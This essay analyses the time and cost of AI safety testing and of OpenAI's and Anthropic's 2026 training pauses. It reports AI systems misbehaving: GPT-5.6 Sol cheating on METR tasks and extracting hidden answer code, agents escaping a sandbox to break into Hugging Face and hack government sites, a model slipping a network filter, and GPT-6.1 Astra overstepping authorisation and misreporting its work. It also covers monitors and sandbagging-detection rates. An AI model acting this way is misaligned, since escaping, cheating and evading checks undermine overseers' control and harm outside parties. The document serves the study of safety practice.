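Suppose automated tests take three days, outside evaluators need eight and expert red-teamers need ten, and all of them start when training ends. Fixing what they find takes four days, retesting three and the final review two. The model is ready after 10 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 19 days. Finishing the automated tests overnight would not shorten the wait, because the experts still need ten days. If the experts and outside evaluators start a week early on a nearly finished version, the wait falls to 12 days. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test unfinished versions, called checkpoints, and OpenAI's critics have objected to this practice.

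### From six months to one week

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises an April 2025 investigation by the Financial Times. Some of that time probably went into making the model more useful, as happened with InstructGPT, so six months overstates the delay due to safety. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), another summary of the investigation, reports that testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months of testing.

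GPT-4o got one week of testing before its release in May 2024. In a Washington Post article that July, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

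A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the team had a single week for testing and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was long enough to complete the tests. The team had anticipated the problem and agreed with company leaders in April that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. It also practised the tests for several weeks and kept human evaluators in several cities on standby, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such preparation is worth the money if it saves a week, because a week's delay would cost the hypothetical developer from the first section about $2 million in margin.

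The practice runs and the fallback plan did make testing more efficient, but the team warned the Safety Advisory Group in advance that it would have little time to analyse the results. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. The preparedness team member said afterwards that they had agreed, "Let's not do it again."

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

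Eleven months later, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models for it told the Financial Times that evaluators now had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious. The sources blamed competition. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports them saying that testing also had fewer resources than before.

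They also complained that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models on specialised data, to see how much they could help with something like a biological weapon, but had done this only with older, weaker models. Their other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the version it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes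 the new version as relying on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, supplemented by in-depth reviews.

The o3 system card, published five days after the investigation, answers part of the criticism. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and again on the versions it was about to launch. It also made helpful-only models by training them further to stop refusing requests, but only training on specialised biology data would show how much a determined expert could add to a model's abilities. The card acknowledges that further fine-tuning could bring out behaviour that the tests had missed.

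### What outside evaluators wrote

METR had access to o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days, and worked on earlier checkpoints. That is longer than the "days" in the newspaper report, but different testers got different amounts of time, so the two accounts are consistent. METR said the work was done "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had connected the models only to simple supporting software and expected more effort to produce higher scores.

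METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. It also sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model any reason to hide its reasoning. The answers made METR more confident in its results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A developer can partly make up for a short test by answering such questions, though the evaluators have to trust the answers. When METR repeated the exercise for the next model, it noted that it had not verified OpenAI's answers.

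METR published a dated log of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI confirmed that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that the tests should ideally be rerun. METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and published its report on 19 November. The evaluation took two weeks, but METR collected nearly all the results in its report after the warning, which came two days before the draft.

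METR could work that fast because most of its testing is automatic. It ran the model on a large set of software tasks and had GPT-5 check 385 of the runs for cheating. GPT-5 flagged 27, and METR staff read those and confirmed 14.

Automation did not help with testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up, and in one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if the runs with cheating were left out. METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A few more weeks with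 the same tests would probably not have helped much, because the tasks were too easy to cheat on and too few of them were long.

| Release | Time for testing | Who reports it | What came up late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Financial Times, through The Decoder | Some concerning abilities, after two months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks | Washington Post, confirmed by an OpenAI employee | Nothing reported |
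| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "Days" for some testers, 15 days for METR | Financial Times; OpenAI | Nothing reported |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks for METR | METR | Nothing reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks for METR | METR | Possible bug in the "final" checkpoint, a week before METR's report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not published | METR | Cheating that left no reliable time horizon |

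The figures in the table measure different things, so they don't show a steady decline. GPT-4's six months covered the whole period before release, GPT-4o's week covered one team's tests, and the later figures mostly describe how long a single outside group had access. GPT-5's four weeks may have been a recovery from o3's 15 days, or METR may have got access earlier in the same process.

OpenAI also controls what evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything based on unreleased models. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and none of its conclusions changed. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them, and that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as formal oversight.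 A published complaint about testing time is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside groups work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, far longer than the few weeks it would get before a launch. Apollo will study models during training and internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

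Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

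### Late and missing safety reports

A developer can also save time by delaying or skipping the safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, saying that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's explanation is the better of the two because a model weaker than one already tested adds little new risk, although outsiders would need some test results to confirm that it is weaker. Calling a release experimental gives them no information about risk if the public can use the model anyway. Neither explanation shows that the company skipped the tests, and a late report harms the public less than a missing test. But customers have been using the model for weeks by the time the report appears, so nobody outside the company can object before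 launch.

Some outside evaluations have also come late. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its report on GPT-4o under August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch. But METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on release day. Some results are late because the test didn't exist at launch. In April 2026, a year after releasing o3, OpenAI added a section to the o3 system card on how well a monitor could read the model's reasoning.

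When the Financial Times published its investigation, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that "There's no law saying they have to tell the public" what their models can do. By May 2026, OpenAI had to explain how its practices complied with new laws in California and the European Union, which it did in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026). These laws make it riskier for OpenAI not to publish a report, but they may have less effect on when it tests, since the framework allows risk assessment both during development and after release.

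### Does less time mean worse testing?

A simple model shows how much automation has to achieve to make up for lost time. Suppose one team needs m days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and is as likely to find it on one day as on any other. If n independent teams search for t days, the chance that they all miss it is

e^(−nt/m)

If one team needs 60 days on average to find a particular ability in a model, a team working for six months will miss it about 5 per cent of the time. A team working for one week will miss it 89 per cent of the time, and ten teams working for a week will miss it 31 per cent. A developer would need about 26 teams to match the six-month result in a week.

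Automation can cheaply supply the equivalent of 26 teams, but only if they search in different ways, since 26 copies of one automated test would repeat the same search. OpenAI has acknowledged a version of this problem. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (December 2026) summarises an article in which the company warned that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise the tests. OpenAI now also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour, though the results depend on the agents' methods and resources.

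The automated monitor METR used on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max caught 95 per cent of known cheating in earlier models, but only 79 per cent of artificial examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It still let staff concentrate on 7 per cent of the 385 runs, when reading them all by hand in two days would have been difficult.

Testing checkpoints is reasonable when the final training changes little. The bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows why a developer should confirm this by repeating at least the automated tests on the final version, as OpenAI did with o3. Expert red-teaming is harder to repeat, so if experts saw only an early version, the developer has to argue that nothing they tested has changed.

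OpenAI also held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work. Staged release lets a developer delay some features instead of the whole product, which is usually a smaller loss. It does not reduce testing of the withheld features, but it gives testers no extra time for those already released.

A developer could show that its testing had become more efficient, with the same coverage in fewer days, by publishing a list of its tests for each model. The list would give the date, the version tested and anything dropped since the previous release. The sources claim that resources fell along with time, which suggests skimping, but no such list exists to check this against.

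The developer could get more convincing evidence by planting faults in a model, giving one group of testers a week and another two months, and counting the faults each group finds. Rerunning the short programme on GPT-4 would be easier but less fair, since OpenAI designed its current tests knowing what was wrong with GPT-4.

It would also help to know whether test results can still delay a launch. Under the fallback plan for GPT-4o, a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI released but not the launch date. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter reviews it had introduced since July were slowing its releases.

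## Halted training and a shelved model: OpenAI from July to November 2026

OpenAI introduced those stricter reviews after twice stopping the training of its most advanced models and cancelling the release of a new one. The company has published most of the dates and a few figures, but no total cost.

### Two pauses in ten weeks

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Business Standard reports that the agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant them to stay in the sandbox. OpenAI immediately paused any research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case when other work could resume.

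According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

By September, OpenAI was training its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, so they could practise browsing without touching live sites. On 20 September, a model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got through a gap in the network filters and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop that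 staff expected did not happen. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters | Different for each workload |
| By August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
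| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| Announced 23 October | Live internet access during frontier training | No end date |

### Idle chips and extra monitoring

OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each pause had idled 100,000 chips, the August one would have wasted 33.6 million chip-hours and the September one 26.4 million. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the two pauses would have cost about $180 million in total.

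This estimate is probably too high for August, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and could use the idle chips for other work. It could be too low for September, when the halt also covered evaluation and tool use. It excludes the work of the engineers who rebuilt the research systems, and the delay. In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

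The new monitoring is a smaller daily burden but has no end date. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covered. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before the developer can score the attempt. If a run needs 10 million chip-hours for those attempts, monitoring them adds about 2 million.

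OpenAI's system and Anthropic's latest filter are both cascades, but Anthropic's adds only about 1 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's filter checks a single exchange for dangerous answers, while OpenAI's later stages check an agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions for data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

Training without the live internet may also reduce performance, because stored pages don't change or respond in every way that live ones do. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. It will keep models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not explain this condition.

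OpenAI decided against physically disconnecting its data centres, and its research systems still have the network connections they need to operate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that disconnecting the centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted the extra security would justify the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

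### Why OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at doing complex jobs on its own. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of both. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1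 Astra launch after safety tests*, which cites a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain.

The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means giving up early or taking shortcuts instead of working thoroughly. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting "even when it hits friction". An agent that tries to get round every obstacle will finish more tasks, but it will also get round obstacles meant to stop it.

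In an invented example, an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks. In 80 of them it has a permitted way round. The trade-off is severe in the other 20, where the only way round is to use an account or tool that the user has not authorised.

| How the agent behaves | Permitted tasks finished | Unauthorised actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushes on 90% of the time, whatever the obstacle | 72 | 18 |
| Pushes on 50% of the time, whatever the obstacle | 40 | 10 |
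| Pushes on 90% of the time if there is a permitted way, 10% if not | 72 | 2 |

Making the agent more cautious prevents 8 unauthorised actions but loses 32 legitimate tasks. Teaching it to recognise its limits prevents 16 unauthorised actions and loses no legitimate tasks. The trade-off therefore depends on how well a model can tell permitted workarounds from forbidden ones.

OpenAI's earlier results suggest that developers can improve capability and safety at the same time. OpenAI added decoy targets to the systems surrounding its hardest hacking tasks, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests. GPT-6 Astra, the more capable hacker of the two, never tried to reach them and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

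OpenAI ran these simulations on its own models. The company had also warned that Astra could sometimes evade human oversight, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. Still, GPT-6.1 Astra's poorer results suggest that something went wrong in its training, more than they suggest that persistence always makes models overstep.

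### Performance loss, delay or withheld product

Outsiders can describe the decision as any of three costs, depending on what OpenAI does next. If the company retrains the model to stay within its limits and the new version gives up on more hard tasks, the cost is lost performance. Only OpenAI can measure that loss, because the baseline, GPT-6.1 Astra, is unreleased.

Part of that loss may appear only in test scores. Counting every finished task as a success would give the first agent in the example 90 points and the third 74, although both finish the same 72 permitted tasks. METR had the same problem when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks.

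If OpenAI releases a corrected version later, it will mainly have lost time. The Associated Press reported a delay (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*), while most other outlets reported a cancellation. OpenAI gave no new release date, but in November it wrote of "holding back models like GPT‑6.1 Astra when we need more time", which sounds more like a delay.

Until a successor arrives, GPT-6.1 Astra is a withheld product, which OpenAI has but customers can't buy. The lost sales can be counted as a cost of delay or as a cost of withholding the model, but an estimate that adds the two counts them twice. The performance loss is separate, because it would continue after the corrected version went on sale.

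### What OpenAI lost and what it kept

Customers lost whatever improvement GPT-6.1 Astra would have offered over the models they could still buy, including GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old. On 29 September, during the training halt, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on coding, computer use and professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's.

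Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra could cost OpenAI more because customers can switch to the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens brings in 20 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 4 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra would have given customers a reason to keep paying the higher price. However, Sol presumably needs much less compute, so OpenAI loses less than 16 cents in margin on each request that moves to it, and some of those customers would have switched anyway.

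The monitors that interrupt suspicious work on Astra would also have reduced the benefit of GPT-6.1 Astra's extra persistence. The model overstepped more often, so it would have triggered the monitors more often, and some of the jobs it kept working on would have been interrupted instead of finished.

OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, so it can still use the pretraining. It loses at least part of the later training that made GPT-6.1 Astra different. That kind of training used only a tiny share of the compute for InstructGPT, but the share is probably larger now, since OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs are big enough that it announced restarting one. Staff also have to find out why the model got worse, and what they learn may improve the next one.

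By not releasing the model, OpenAI avoided whatever harm it would have done in customers' accounts. The published information is not enough to estimate that harm. The same week, the company apologised to Australia because its agents had hacked government websites in June, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). A similar incident in a product on sale would have affected paying customers directly.

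### The reviews OpenAI described in November

The day after it cancelled the release, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. They included checking training data by hand, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and monitoring that can automatically stop a training run. The guidelines did not cover models in use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

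On 18 November OpenAI described a process that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment (when customers do). A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own alignment later, when the model has access to more systems. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

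The reviews use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's evidence includes large-scale attempts by its own agents to break out of the training environment, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026).

Each review can cause delay, but an early one can also save money. If OpenAI had noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping halfway through reinforcement learning, it could have corrected the training before paying for the second half. Some faults will still appear late, because a model may overstep only on long tasks with real tools, which employees give it after the first review.

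ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI's new "Control Room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. On 20 September, cutting off the output took about two and a half hours.

### Safety costs or the cost of earlier failures?

OpenAI presented the August pause as a delay required for safety. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, and the company had early evidence that Astra might. On this reading, OpenAI paused because the model was more dangerous, and would have done so without any incident.

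The dates don't fit this account well. OpenAI says it determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities. If the two-week pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before that determination. The company may have had preliminary evidence before the 7th, but in September it said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems.

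The other reading is that OpenAI incurred these losses because it had put off safety work. Before July it did not monitor all training and inference that used tools. It later concluded that the safeguards already on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The Stack noted that stronger monitoring, alignment or security alone might have been enough.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar point about OpenAI in August, claiming that Anthropic's guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. That claim deserves little weight, because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems by then.

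OpenAI could have avoided only some of the delay. A careful developer would also have needed isolation and monitoring, including the extra 20 per cent of compute, but could have done much of the engineering while training continued. Most of the August standstill therefore resulted from doing that work late. The September halt looks even more like the result of earlier mistakes, since it followed a misconfigured filter and a failed automatic stop. But while training was stopped, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that isolates models. A more careful company might have missed those too, and would have needed time to fix them.

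Both pauses count in full under the definition of the alignment tax, because a developer that did no safety work would have kept training. The costs of the incidents themselves do not count, because that developer would also have to investigate break-ins, apologise and deal with lawsuits, probably more often. Safety work can reduce those costs, so they belong on the other side of the comparison.

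The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a pure safety cost. OpenAI treats it as separate from the training halt, and its tests found the problem before the model reached any customers. The regression could still be called a failure of alignment training, but by that standard the three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February, and any retraining after a bad test result, would also count as losses from a mistake.

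If caution caused the standstill, other developers can save money by being less careful, but if most of it came from isolating and monitoring models too late, they would save more by doing that work before a model escapes.

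## A training delay without an incident: Anthropic in November 2026

OpenAI halted training after its models had escaped. Anthropic announced delays on 30 November 2026, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted them. He wrote in an essay that the company was putting off the training of its next model by at least six weeks "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

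In its October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which four of its models reached real computer systems during hacking tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The models got out because an error left a test environment connected to the internet. In the prospectus, Anthropic attributed the training delay to a different problem, the risk that someone would steal the next model. Amodei's account is therefore plausible, though it comes from the company itself.

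### Four delays at four stages

The essay covered four separate decisions, which some news reports confused with one another. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but they apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train.

| What Anthropic delayed | What ends the delay | Main cost |
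| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of the next model, from November to January | At least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress | The next model arrives later |
| General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers; no date | Sales of finished models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing and stronger monitoring; no published length | Employees work with a weaker model |
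| Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days | Slower research for two weeks |

Anthropic is using the six weeks partly to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Mathur reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters, is improving its pretraining data and practice environments, and now assesses major new algorithms for safety before using them in training. The security work has to be finished before training begins, because a thief could copy even a partly trained model. The case for finishing the data work by then is weaker, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their added documents even when they added them late in base-model training.

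The release pause affects finished models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic could presumably have made the filters stricter and accepted more false refusals, as it did with Fable 5's biology filter in June, but this time it chose to wait. Amodei didn't name the paused models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began after that date or did not cover those two models.

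Limiting a model's internal use slows Anthropic's own work, since Claude writes most of the company's code, but it does not reduce sales at first. Amodei called the release and internal delays "costly" but gave no figure for either.

### What a 14-day wait costs

The 14-day wait applies to any new model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people involved. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and he wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

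If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of D days sets the research back by

D × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, a 14-day wait sets Anthropic back about 1.3 days, and the wait Amodei wants from Congress would set it back 5 to 8 days. If the new model makes research 50 per cent faster, the setbacks are about 5 days and 20 to 30 days. The rule therefore slows research only slightly while AI is a modest help, and more as AI takes over the research, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

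The wait may also overlap with other delays. If Anthropic restricts a new model for a month while it strengthens its monitoring, the 14 days pass during that month and add no further delay.

### How much is six weeks?

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial". He reasons that the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads its nearest US rival by three months, six weeks is almost half of that lead, and it is about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

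A six-week delay also matters more now than it used to. METR, which spent almost three months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a delay of about 12 weeks would have at the old pace. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, gives the range of METR's estimate as 1.3 to 3 times, which would make the equivalent delay 8 to 18 weeks.

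Smaller-scale work continues during the delay. In a note to the essay, Amodei said this would recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report. The chips that would have run the pretraining can also be used for other work, such as serving customers waiting for compute, but Anthropic hasn't said how it is using them.

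Only part of the delay counts towards the alignment tax, as with the security work that spring, because Anthropic's prospectus mentioned protecting intellectual property as well as model weights. Anthropic has not published how it divided the six weeks between security and alignment.

None of the four delays is a permanent commitment. Amodei describes the company's actions as "first steps" that it hopes "to formalize over time", and he calls the 14-day wait an experiment. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

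### Why the shares rose

Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days. Its shares opened about 7 per cent higher on 30 November, Nolan reports, and closed at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent. The essay was probably public before trading began at 9:30 in New York. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) has a creation time of 9:07, though another time stamp on it reads 10:04.

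Investors may have liked the essay, but its main news was public before the shares were listed. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and warned that such delays could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. The release pause and the 14-day wait were newer, but neither is an obvious reason to pay more for the company.

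There were several other possible reasons for the rise:

- MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds copy, added Anthropic at the close of trading that same day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that those funds then have to buy the shares, and traders who knew this could buy first.
- An analyst estimated that Anthropic's run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.
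- Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts doubted them.
- The shares were already recovering. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, below the issue price of $83, and had regained $18 by the last close before the essay. They went on to close at $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report.

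A sell-off in AI shares had also recently pushed the main US index into a correction, according to a Scripps News headline. To isolate the essay's effect, an economist would subtract that day's movement in similar shares and compare the remainder with Anthropic's normal daily swings, but six earlier days of trading were too few to establish what was normal.

Even if nothing else had moved Anthropic's share price, it might not have revealed the cost of a six-week delay. At a run rate of $81 billion, the company takes in about $9.3 billion in six weeks. Losing all of that, which is far more than a delay to a future model would cost directly, would equal about 0.6 per cent of its market value before the essay. The shares rose by more than 25 times as much in one day. Losing its lead for good would cost Anthropic much more, but investors could not have known on 30 November whether that would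 happen.

The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, because the other causes would probably not have offset a very large fall, though they could easily have offset one of 2 or 3 per cent.

### Too small?

Some critics thought Anthropic had done too little. Tech Trenches points out that the company held back Mythos from February to June, which Amodei said in October had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Six weeks is modest by comparison, and Anthropic still released the products that bring in revenue this quarter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" even if other companies copy them, so he doubts that racing to the frontier to set an example is worthwhile.

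Others want a ban on recursive self-improvement instead of a waiting period. More than 100 protesters called for one outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The 14-day trial is also at most a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic could have tried 60 days itself, but it would have been the only developer waiting that long.

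### Self-serving?

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motive for the delay. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account by Freedom Bunker that collects hostile reactions, reproduces a post accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. The post also claims that Anthropic wants a legal speed limit so that competitors have to wait for it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents keep others out.

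Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic missed its schedule, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The best evidence against this is the prospectus, where Anthropic disclosed the delay as a business risk a month before Amodei presented it as an act of responsibility. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably did postpone something, but the prospectus doesn't show how long the training would have been delayed anyway.

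The request for legislation is weak evidence of motive, because a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and one that wanted to hold its competitors back would both ask for the same law. If Anthropic waits 60 days alone, it loses 60 days of using its best model to build the next one, while its rivals lose none. If every US developer has to wait, the gaps between them stay roughly the same.

Anthropic could address some of these doubts with little effort. It has already given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could confirm the day pretraining starts and check a log of which research jobs used a new model in its first 14 days. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei does not say that anyone will make such checks.

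### What rivals released in the meantime

Google kept up its pace of releases, bringing out four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between the beginning of October and 18 November. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon ranked first on a public index of coding agents and third on a broader index of general ability. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Fable 5.2.

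Google also limits Argon, the most powerful of the four, to selected organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon*, and plans to do the same with a cybersecurity version of Neon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was also on sale by then. On 4 November the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Freedom Bunker puts 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one ranking.

These launches show that customers had plenty of alternatives during Anthropic's release pause. They are little evidence of how far the pretraining delay set Anthropic back, because developers had pretrained the models on sale in November months earlier. If a rival began pretraining its next model in November while Anthropic waited, customers would notice the difference only when both companies' models came out in 2027.

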